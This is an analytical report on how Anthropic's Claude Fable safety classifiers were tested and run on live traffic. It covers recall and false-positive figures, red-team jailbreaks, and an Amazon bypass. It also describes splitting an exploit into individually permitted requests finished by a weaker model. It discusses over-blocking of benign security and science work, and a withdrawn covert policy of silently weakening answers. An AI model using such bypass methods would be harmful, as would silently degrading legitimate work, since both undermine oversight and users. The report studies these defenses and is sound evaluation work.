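Anthropic developed and tested a nuclear classifier even though it isn't allowed to know much about nuclear weapons. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year probing Claude models in a secure setting. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons work from benign nuclear topics, written at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic built the classifier from that list. The agency couldn't share secrets and Anthropic couldn't share users' conversations, so Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic test prompts modelled on NNSA examples, and the agency checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels.

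In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. All its errors were misses, which made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts but 3.8% of the whole test set, so nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning.

A classifier that flagged everything would have scored about 73%, so the headline accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The false-positive rate is also uncertain. The test produced no false flags among 135 benign prompts, but the true rate for such prompts could still be as high as 2.2% at 95% confidence. A test of this size can't support Anthropic's conclusion that the system "would not flag" legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

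The partners repeatedly tested the classifier and improved it with the agency's feedback. If the published score comes from prompts that also guided those improvements, it will be somewhat too high.

Anthropic then ran the classifier as an experimental monitor on a percentage of Claude traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. These conversations fell between the clearly harmful and clearly benign examples in the synthetic set. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussion of current events.

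The classifier also correctly flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who sent them as part of their routine work and didn't know it was running. This was a fair test of whether the classifier worked outside the laboratory. But the testers' prompts were meant to be concerning, like the synthetic ones, so they offer little evidence about a real proliferator who is trying to look like a student.

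### Cyber tests on Claude Fable

The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 use the same two stages. To see whether they would catch serious hacking, Anthropic ran them on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model has to build a working exploit for a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, given the flawed version and the patch that fixes it. Each of the benchmark's 41 flaws got ten runs of up to 300 turns. The classifiers flagged 407 of the 410 runs (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns.

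The 99% recall is measured per run, so it is compatible with very low recall per request. If every turn had the same independent 3.7% chance of being flagged, the first flag would come at turn 27 on average, and almost every 300-turn run would be flagged at least once. The real gap is probably smaller, since an agent may spend its first turns reading code, which need not look offensive. Whether turn 27 is early enough depends on how far the model has got by then.

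ExploitBench also contains no benign work, so it provides no false-positive rate. Anthropic says it put coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner. Its standard over-refusal test did not capture the effect on users. Fable 5 declined 0.01% of benign prompts on sensitive subjects when reached directly through the API, and 0.49% in the Claude app, even though at launch it rerouted almost all biology queries. Either the test contained few biology prompts, or it did not count a prompt as refused if the fallback model answered it. On a model with fallbacks, the refusal rate can be much lower than the false-positive rate.

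Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, more thoroughly. The classifiers caught every harmful example in a combined set from the prohibited and high-risk bands, a recall of 100%. A test can't measure improvement on a perfect score, so the next version will need harder examples.

Anthropic used real traffic for its benign tests, which is a clear improvement on synthetic prompts. One test sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and a language model applied Anthropic's policy to select the purely defensive ones, such as patching a known flaw or containing a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic expected the higher rate because it had chosen a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

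Requiring sessions to be purely defensive excludes many of the hardest cases. A tester who writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and then fixes it, has done some offensive work for a defensive purpose. The grader would probably exclude that session, so the test could not measure how often the classifier blocks such people. Some evidence on this kind of borderline work comes from ALICE, one of the outside firms that tested the Fable 5 safeguards. It could not complete any of its assigned tasks, but it found that the classifiers blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently.

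Another test covered vulnerability searches, for which Anthropic had changed both the rules and the classifier. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code for any user, but not in compiled binaries, the finished programs that a computer runs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic blocks searches of binaries even though it admits that some people have innocent reasons for them. The distinction is unusually practical because a classifier can detect the file type without having to infer who the user is.

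On this test, Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive searching than Fable 5 and about as little as Opus 5. Sonnet 5 did not catch everything in the binary set. However, Anthropic drew the samples from traffic its monitoring probes had picked up, so the test excludes any harmful searches the probes missed and may overstate recall. A sample from all traffic would avoid this problem but contain very few relevant requests.

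The newest version, Fable 5.2, came out in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If both statements hold for the same set of requests, more than half of what the earlier classifiers blocked did not need blocking. The figure would not show whether the classifiers had become more accurate or the rules more lenient. A company can reduce its blocks either way, as the change to source code in Fable 5.1 illustrates.

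Outsiders can measure some false positives. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to Fable 5 and used Opus 4.8 as a control. Because the questions cover a range of subjects, the method can show which fields have the most false positives. But exam questions are easy cases and little like the work of a professional virologist or penetration tester. The results, like every score in a system card, also go out of date because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model.

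### The scores by domain

The table lists the results for each domain, including those of the probe for the Beam model that Alfano and colleagues tested. "Not looked up" marks a missing figure that the company may have published.

| Domain | Classifier | Test set | Harmful traffic caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Jailbreaks that would get past Claude's training | About 95% | Refusals up 0.38 points |
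| Same | Next-generation version | 198,000 attempts by testers; one month of live traffic | All but one high-risk vulnerability; no recall figure | 0.05% of queries |
| Nuclear weapons | Classifier built with the NNSA | Hundreds of synthetic prompts | 94.8% | None |
| Biology | Fable 5, after retraining | Anthropic's own tests | Still "generally" triggers; no recall figure | Biology fallbacks down about 85% |
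| Cyber | Fable 5 | 410 ExploitBench runs | 99.3% of runs | Higher than Fable 5.1 on defensive coding |
| Cyber | Fable 5.1 | Harmful examples from two bands; defensive sessions from real traffic | 100% | Lower than Fable 5, higher than Opus 5 |
| Cyber | Fable 5.2 | Early tests | Not looked up | 55% fewer blocks |
| Cyber | Probe for Beam | 1,000 harmful and 750 benign requests | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Biology and cyber | OpenAI's monitors | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up |
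| Biology and cyber | Google's monitors | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up |

This table doesn't show which classifier is best or whether one domain is easier than another, because no two rows use the same kind of test. The probe for Beam has the lowest recall, but its test counted single requests, while the 99.3% for Fable 5 counts long runs in which the classifiers had many chances to flag something. The Beam test also used benign requests about cybersecurity, which are much harder to recognize as benign than the general traffic used to measure the 0.05%.

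Only three rows give both recall and a false-positive rate for the same classifier, and in the first of these the two figures come from different collections of prompts. Most of the benign sets are too small to confirm the very low false-positive rates needed when misuse is rare. A month of live traffic is large enough, but nobody has labelled all of it.

### When attackers adapt

A fixed test set is also limited because it doesn't adapt to the classifier. An outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, both plain and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model complied with none of them. But when staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute developed their own methods against the same safeguards, they found a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single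 offensive cyber questions.

Both results can be true because the first measures resistance to attacks the developers could have prepared for, while the second measures resistance to people who see what fails and try something else. After about two more days, the institute's team could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious agent run, but not reliably through a complete one. The institute warned that these findings were interim and that the time its staff needed does not measure the safeguards' relative strength. Anthropic expects classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect.

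The contests gave more favourable results. By June 5, 2026, participants in the public contest had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and succeeded on only two tasks, both among the simpler and more dual-use ones. A private contest on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. But participants worked under two restrictions that a real attacker would not face. They had no API access, which prevented highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

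Anthropic's internal test removes some of these handicaps. An automated attacker, built on a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, gets up to 400 turns to make a target model complete a short hacking task. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, but on only 5% against Fable 5. The attacker was the same in each case, and the gap is far too large to be noise. With a revised set of tasks in September, it succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5. The newer classifiers were less likely to block defensive work but not noticeably easier to break.

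A company can also retrain a classifier after an attack, as Anthropic did when researchers at Amazon reported a bypass. That bypass led to US export controls on the model, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The retrained classifier's score of over 99% measures recall on a technique the developers already knew, so it offers little assurance about the next one. The original miss was also less serious than it might appear, because the bypass had reached a task inside the safety margin. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

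Outside testers also mostly failed to get harmful help from Fable 5.1. The firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. In another 24 scenarios involving known vulnerabilities, the attacker obtained no working exploits, although the model did identify flaws, which Anthropic's policy allows.

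Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits. It never obtained a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone, and the classifiers blocked requests that stated the objective. The firm reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was the repair of a flaw, which its rules permit. In the other ten, each request that Fable 5.1 answered was also permitted when judged alone. Four of those ten sessions still ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

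Under the usual scoring, the classifiers made no mistakes in those four sessions. They labeled each request as the policy required, and an exploit still resulted, as expected from the decomposition experiments. How much this matters depends on what Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided. If so, the testers gained little from using Fable 5.1. Running the same four tasks with only the weaker model would show whether Anthropic is right.

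## What happened when classifiers ran on live traffic

Anthropic's releases of Claude Fable between June and November 2026 show what happened when classifiers tuned for severe misuse ran on customers' ordinary work instead of inputs chosen by test designers. The company changed the classifiers four times in five months and usually published how often they intervened.

### Launch and suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model quickly. It published the figure on launch day and attributed it to "early data", so it probably describes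 people with early access, not the general public.

Outside testers saw much higher rates on some kinds of work, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates are compatible with Anthropic's because benchmarks contain far more science than the average customer's session.

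Vals AI's results also show that an average can hide the effect on the people most affected. Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 had correctly answered the blocked questions that make up this difference, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the set. Exam questions with known answers are harmless, so nearly all of those blocks were unnecessary, though Anthropic had chosen to block most biology and chemistry.

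The first version of the classifiers ran on public traffic for only about three days. On June 12, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), Amazon engineers gave the US Commerce Department a report on Fable 5, and within hours the model was offline. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A script that Willison (2026) was running about once a minute got its last reply just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time that day.

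The government considered the bypass serious enough to justify export controls. Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and concluded that the bypass was a borderline case involving routine defensive work, mainly because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is a secondhand account, but the government did lift the controls on June 30.

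No accepted scale existed for settling such a disagreement. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft the jailbreak severity scale described earlier, and argued that without such a scale, governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic based its defence of its classifiers on the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100. A request to chain several exploits scores about 90, an ambiguous search for vulnerabilities about 60, a probably benign question about network settings about 40, and ordinary coding less than 20. To block only the harmful and ambiguous requests, a provider could set its threshold at 50. To add a safety margin, it might lower the threshold to 30 and knowingly block the question about network settings too.

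The lower threshold catches harmful requests that the classifier scores too low, and it makes jailbreaks less useful. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 25 points, the ambiguous search falls to 35. It would get past a threshold of 50, but the lower one still blocks it. The question about network settings falls to 15 and gets through, which gives an attacker very little. The request to chain exploits stays blocked under either threshold.

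Anthropic considered the Amazon technique a minor jailbreak of this kind. The classifier failed by letting through something Anthropic meant to block, but a count of misses would give that failure the same weight as letting through a working attack on a power grid.

The margin blocks legitimate requests every day, whether or not anyone is attempting a jailbreak. Anthropic expected the extra blocks on Fable 5 to frustrate people but judged this better than delaying the release, since most users did not need the blocked topics.

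The margin also makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. In its June and August posts, Anthropic uses the term for benign requests that it blocks on purpose. Its system card for Fable 5.1 instead defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes those requests. A company could therefore report a low false-positive rate while blocking many requests it believes are harmless.

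### Five months of changes

| Date in 2026 | Change | Published result | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | All blocked topics, in early data |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked; more benign coding flagged | One technique; no figure for the extra benign flags |
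| August 7 | Anthropic rewrites the biology rules | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | Anthropic's tests across its products |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 launches with new cyber rules | Cyber interventions down about 60% per session | Average for Claude Code users |
| November | Fable 5.2 launches | Blocks down about 55%: cyber about 60%, biology about 40% | Early tests in Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork |

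The July classifier blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the change. Three days after the model returned, Antipov (2026) reported the same problem in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab. Anthropic's admission is the stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, but it does not include the size of the increase.

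The August figure has since been described in different ways. When Anthropic announced the biology update, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen 85% in its tests. In September, it described the 85% as the fall for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) then reported that medical or biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. A patient asking about a blood test might well see a drop that large, but a virologist would not, because virology stayed blocked.

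The September figure for cybersecurity is more seriously ambiguous, because Anthropic's announcement describes the 60% once as a fall in false positives and once as a fall in interventions per session. The two are equivalent only if every block that disappeared had been a mistake. But Anthropic attributes part of the fall to a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, so some of those blocks had been correct under the old rules.

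The Amazon technique had made Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained the July classifier to block the technique. Two months later, any user could ask Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code. Much of what counted as a bypass at the time of the June suspension may therefore have been permitted by September, although writing exploits remained blocked.

Anthropic measured the 60% fall against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which by September presumably included the stricter classifier from July. If that classifier had raised cyber blocks by a quarter, a 60% fall would have left them at half their launch level (1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5). The system card says Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, so the improvement was real, but part of the fall may have only reversed July's increase.

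In Pogorelec's breakdown of the November figures, blocks fell by 60% for cyber and 40% for biology. The total fell by 55%. If those two domains accounted for all the blocks, cyber made up about three-quarters of the earlier blocks and about two-thirds of those remaining on Fable 5.2. These shares are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

Multiplying the September and November figures suggests that cyber blocks fell to about 16% of their level under the previous Fable 5 safeguards (0.4 × 0.4). This estimate may be off because the September figure is for Claude Code, while the November one also covers Anthropic's chat app and Cowork. Most of the published results come from testing around each release, which is closer to live use than synthetic prompts are but doesn't establish what happened over the following months.

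### What a block rate contains

Even an accurate block rate differs from a false-positive rate, because it combines correct blocks, deliberate blocks of probably benign work, and errors.

| Kind of session | Sessions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 48 |
| Dual-use work that the rules block | 1,000 | 952 |
| Probably benign, inside the safety margin | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Clearly benign | 96,450 | 600 |
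| Total | 100,000 | 4,000 |

The block rate is 4%, similar to what Anthropic reported at launch. If the provider counts only blocks it did not intend, the false-positive rate is 600 out of 96,450, or 0.6%. Counting blocks in the safety margin as well raises it to 3.0%. If the classifier is meant to detect harmful intent, every blocked professional is also a false positive, and the rate reaches almost 4%. Precision varies even more, from 85% on the provider's most generous definition to 25% when margin blocks count as mistakes and 1.2% when only blocks of harmful sessions count as correct.

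The same provider could cut its blocks by 60% just by removing the margin, which accounts for 2,400 of the 4,000. Its classifier would be no more accurate, and the 600 users with clearly benign work would still be blocked. Someone who saw only the 60% figure could not tell whether the classifier had improved.

The September reduction cannot be applied to the launch figure to conclude that only 2% of Fable sessions now involve a fallback, because the two figures use different units. If an update cuts interventions from ten to four in each of ten sessions, interventions per session fall by 60%, but the share of sessions with at least one intervention does not change.

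The same flag can also have different effects in different products. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to Opus 4.8. Developers who used Fable 5 through the API got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the text of the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. A count of visible refusals would miss requests rerouted to another model, as well as interventions that a company does not disclose. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew one such intervention, which limited AI-development requests.

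### What fewer blocks at equal robustness can prove

Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous model's. Without that claim, the 55% fall in blocks could simply mean weaker protection. If the claim is true, and the rules, the traffic and the strength of the attacks stayed the same, the fall would mean that the classifier had become better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

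Traffic usually changes after a provider starts blocking requests. A penetration tester who is blocked constantly may move to another company's model, and a programmer may learn which phrases to avoid. Professionals who obtain verified access may stop sending their work to the general model. Each of these changes lowers the block rate even if the classifier stays the same. Comparing two versions of the classifier on the same requests would remove this problem.

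Robustness is also much harder to measure than blocks. In the tests of Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information on 2 of 200 questions. If the attacker's true success rate was 1% and a later version of the classifier doubled it to 2%, the attacker would still succeed on two or fewer questions in about 24% of such tests, making the weaker classifier look at least as robust.

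Most robustness tests also look for universal jailbreaks or for attacks on a fixed list of tasks. The contest before Fable 5's launch produced no universal jailbreak, but this did not rule out a narrower bypass like the one Amazon's researchers reported days later. The safety margin is meant to contain such narrow attacks. A smaller margin might not change how many universal jailbreaks testers find, but it would let narrow ones reach further.

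Evidence from use cannot fill this gap by itself, because there is no record of the attacks a classifier misses comparable to the record of what it blocks. An attacker who succeeds has no reason to report it. The Amazon bypass became known because researchers looked for one and told the authorities.

The equal-robustness claim is still plausible. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 covered blocks on defensive coding as well as resistance to an automated attacker. They support a real improvement in accuracy on defensive coding, however much the new rules contributed to the total. Judging Fable 5.2 in the same way would require results for both versions on the same attacks and the same benign sessions.

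### The cost to legitimate users

Security researchers complained almost as soon as Fable 5 appeared. Matt Suiche, who works at the AI security startup Tolmo, told TechCrunch that a request to "write secure code" was classified as cybersecurity work and sent to the weaker model (repeated in The Context, 2026). He thought a keyword had probably triggered the switch. Anthropic's two-stage design makes a simple keyword list unlikely, but a classifier trained to be very cautious about a subject can behave much like one.

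The evidence supports Suiche's complaint better than his explanation. Anthropic puts secure coding in its benign band, but in September it listed secure coding first among the defensive tasks that its revised classifiers would interrupt less often. The others were patching known vulnerabilities, responding to incidents, containing break-ins and managing defensive settings. The company had evidently been blocking enough of this work to want to reduce it.

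The classifiers also disrupted long agent runs. On Agents' Last Exam, they labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The switched tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the switch may not explain the whole gap. But a user who chose Fable 5 for a long scientific task could still receive work partly done by Opus 4.8, which passed only 15.8% of the tasks when it worked alone.

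How much capability a fallback withholds depends on the task. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 without the extra safeguards, with Opus 5, which verified security professionals could use in September. In a test of finding flaws in open-source software, the two were almost equal: Mythos 5.1 produced at least a crash in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. In a test of building exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Blocking bug searches therefore withheld little from attackers or defenders, while blocking exploit development withheld a great deal from both. This supports Anthropic's decision to allow bug searches but not exploit development. However, ordinary Fable users fell back to the older Opus 4.8, so the gap may have been wider for them.

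Some customers responded by spreading their work over several models. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla has a financial interest in customers using more than one model, but his account fits the case of the engineer described earlier who finished a security repair with the openly available GLM 5.3. Spreading work this way also reduces safety, because once part of a project goes to another provider, neither company has the whole sequence of requests. If the user runs an openly available model on their own machine, no provider has any record of that part of the work.

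These accounts show that false positives occurred and what they were like, but not how common they were, because complaints don't reveal the total number of sessions and people whose work goes smoothly seldom write about it. If a service handled a million sessions a day and fell back in 4% of them, 40,000 sessions a day could lead to complaints, enough to fill a forum even if most users never noticed a problem. Some complaints may also concern blocks that the provider intended, and readers often can't tell from the user's description alone. A lack of complaints doesn't show that a classifier is working well either, since users who give up and leave don't appear in later figures.

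OpenAI has a similar arrangement for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, which Franceschi-Bicchierai compares with Anthropic's verification programme in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. The jump in GPT-6 Astra's exploit results under Daybreak Blue, described earlier, gives some idea of how much OpenAI's default safeguards withhold from unverified defenders. But that result covers only exploit tasks, with no ordinary coding, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 5% of sessions or show which company interrupts more legitimate work.

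### What would make live error rates checkable

With little extra work, a provider could make its block rate much more informative by stating the unit, such as requests or sessions, and reporting the rate separately for each subject and product. It would also need to date each change to the rules, the threshold and the classifier. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether a fall in blocks followed a new policy or a better classifier.

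Separating errors from intended blocks would require reviewers to label a random sample of blocked requests as harmful, dual-use, inside the safety margin or clearly benign. A sample of 1,000 would give the share in each group to within about 3 percentage points, and labelling it would be modest work for a company of Anthropic's size. The reviewers should include people from outside the company, working from published rules, because a provider that labels its own blocks may be lenient about doubtful ones. Reporting how often the reviewers disagreed would show how much of the error rate depends on judgement.

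Comparisons between versions would be more useful if the provider ran the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and published how many requests only the old one blocked and how many only the new one blocked. Suppose the old version blocks 1,000 requests and the new one blocks 450. The new version may have released 550 requests and blocked no new ones, or it may have released 700 and started blocking 150 that used to go through. Blocks fall by 55% in both cases, but in the second, the update would make work harder for many users. Reviewers could then examine the released requests. If even 1% of 550 were harmful, the update would have let through five or six harmful requests that the old classifier stopped.

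Measuring misses requires a different method. For the hypothetical provider, with 1 in-scope request in 100,000 and a recall of 95%, only about one unflagged request in 2 million is a miss, so no practical random sample would find enough of them. The provider could sample requests with higher risk scores more heavily, as Pinterest does with content that breaks its rules. It could also plant test requests in live traffic without telling the people who run the classifier. Reports from outsiders would also help. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and it could publish how many valid reports it receives and how severe they are. The number would depend on how many people were looking, so it would be more useful with an estimate of their effort.

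Anthropic holds much of the data that such an audit would need because it retains traffic for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives. But since September it has let eligible business customers use Fable without retention until their own storage is ready, so a sample of retained traffic would leave out many large companies. Those customers know what their staff had permission to do, so they could label their own blocked sessions more accurately than Anthropic could and share the counts without handing over the conversations.

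## Recognising requests for autonomous AI research

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with cyber and biology safeguards and a classifier for requests to help build frontier language models, the most capable models of their time. These requests are harder to label than requests about hacking or biological weapons. A break-in has a victim, and a weapons project involves a pathogen or toxin that a classifier can learn to recognise, but training a language model usually involves no attack and no forbidden material.

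The individual steps are also ordinary. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The running phase includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large computing clusters healthy, and a bank that trains its own fraud detector has to do similar work.

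Concern about autonomous AI research depends on its scale, how little a person supervises it, and who ends up with the resulting model. Anthropic's classifier targets frontier development whether or not it is autonomous. It covers an engineer's question about designing AI chips, but probably not an agent that runs small academic experiments alone for a week. A provider would have to examine whole sessions to detect autonomy, because a single request rarely shows how long an agent has worked without help.

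### One bug, three users

Suppose three people send an AI model the same training loop, the code that repeatedly adjusts the parameters of a model being trained. Each complains that results get worse whenever training resumes after an interruption. The loop saves the parameters but not the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that bases each adjustment partly on earlier ones. The fix is a few lines of code that save and reload the optimiser's state along with the parameters.

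| User | Training run | What happens after the answer | Within Anthropic's stated scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | A tiny model on one processor, for a course | The student pastes in the fix | No |
| Safety researcher | A mid-sized model on 64 processors, trained without texts about weapons to find out what it fails to learn | An agent repeats the run and reports the results | Unclear, since this is pretraining but not at the frontier |
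| Frontier developer | A new flagship model on tens of thousands of processors | An agent watches the run for weeks and makes further repairs unasked | Yes |

The three requests have the same topic and exercise the same capability, and none of the users means any harm. If 900 students, 90 safety researchers and 10 frontier developers each sent this request, blocking every request to stop the developers would have a precision of 1%. The provider might learn the size of the run from an attached log, but a developer's engineers could leave the log out and send only the lines with the bug.

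The safety researcher's case is hard to classify even if the provider knows everything about it, because experts would still have to agree on how large a run counts as frontier work and whether its purpose matters.

### Anthropic's hidden limits

Anthropic described its classifier in the system card it published with Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It gave three examples of frontier development: pretraining pipelines, which prepare the data for a model's main round of training and run that training; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the computation over many processors; and accelerator design, the design of specialised chips for that computation.

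Willison (2026) quoted the original passage, which distinguished this safeguard from the others. Fable 5 would still answer flagged requests itself, but less well and without notifying the user. Anthropic listed three possible methods: prompt modification, which changes the instructions the model receives; steering vectors, which shift its activations in a chosen direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small part of it.

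Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For the hypothetical provider with 100 million requests a day, that would be about 30,000 a day. The estimate doesn't show how many of the affected requests would come from frontier developers, or how many of those developers' requests the classifier would miss.

Critics objected within hours. According to Goldman, Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described the policy as "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared the policy would prevent academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest.

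Anthropic reversed the hidden part of the policy almost at once. It apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and issued a revised card on June 11. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests did. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The revised card keeps the three examples of frontier development and adds that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Its description of the safeguard omits the earlier estimates of affected traffic and organisations, so the 0.03% should not be applied to the visible version. The card predates Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic may have moved this boundary since then, as it did the one for finding software vulnerabilities.

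### Why a hidden limit can be narrower

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic gave a technical reason for hiding the limits. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company wrote, whereas it could aim invisible ones more narrowly and ship them quickly "with very few false positives".

An attacker who is notified of every flag can keep changing a request until the notices stop. A wide safety margin makes this harder. If the attacker gets no notice and only a somewhat worse answer, it is much harder to tell which changes worked, so the provider has less need for a margin.

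The margin could add many false flags relative to such rare traffic. Suppose the hidden version flagged 0.03% of traffic, all of it correctly. If a visible version caught the same requests but also wrongly flagged another 0.1% of all traffic, it would flag 0.13% in total, and only 23% of its flags would be correct.

However, each hidden mistake does more damage than a visible one. A student who learns of a fallback can rephrase the question, try another model or complain, but one who receives a weakened answer without knowing it may spend days looking for the error in their own code. An academic measuring Fable's skill at AI research might unknowingly publish the score of a deliberately weakened model.

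Hidden limits also deprive the provider of error reports, because users who don't know they were flagged have no reason to explain what they were doing. Anthropic could still review a sample of flagged requests, but its reviewers would often lack the deciding fact, such as that the run was a course project. Outsiders would also have had no practical way to check the claim of very few false positives.

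It is also unclear how long the secrecy would have worked against a determined rival. Anthropic had announced the policy, so a suspicious developer could have sent the same problems to several models, or through several accounts, and compared the answers. The comparison would be less informative on the hardest problems, because other models might not match Fable even at its full strength. Unlike most students, a frontier developer could afford to run such comparisons routinely.

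Critics disagreed about whether making the limits visible was enough. Interconnects said Anthropic had the right to use visible cyber and biology filters, though frustrating, and called the hidden limits the damaging part. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing this kind of work.

### Whether to restrict the work at all

Anthropic's main reason for the restriction is that Claude could help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic also worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it says it is uncertain how severe these risks are. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but they mainly restrain companies that intend to comply, while a classifier can also slow companies that don't.

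According to the same card, Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also did not observe AI doubling the company's pace of progress for a sustained period. Tests by METR, an independent evaluation group, were consistent with this assessment.

The case for the restriction therefore depends on many small contributions to work that people still direct. This concern is reasonable, since a developer can gain a lot from thousands of minor repairs, but it makes an acceptable error rate for the classifier very hard to set. The earlier calculation of acceptable error rates required an estimate of the harm that each correct block prevents, and nobody can say how much harm follows from one repaired training loop, even at a frontier developer.

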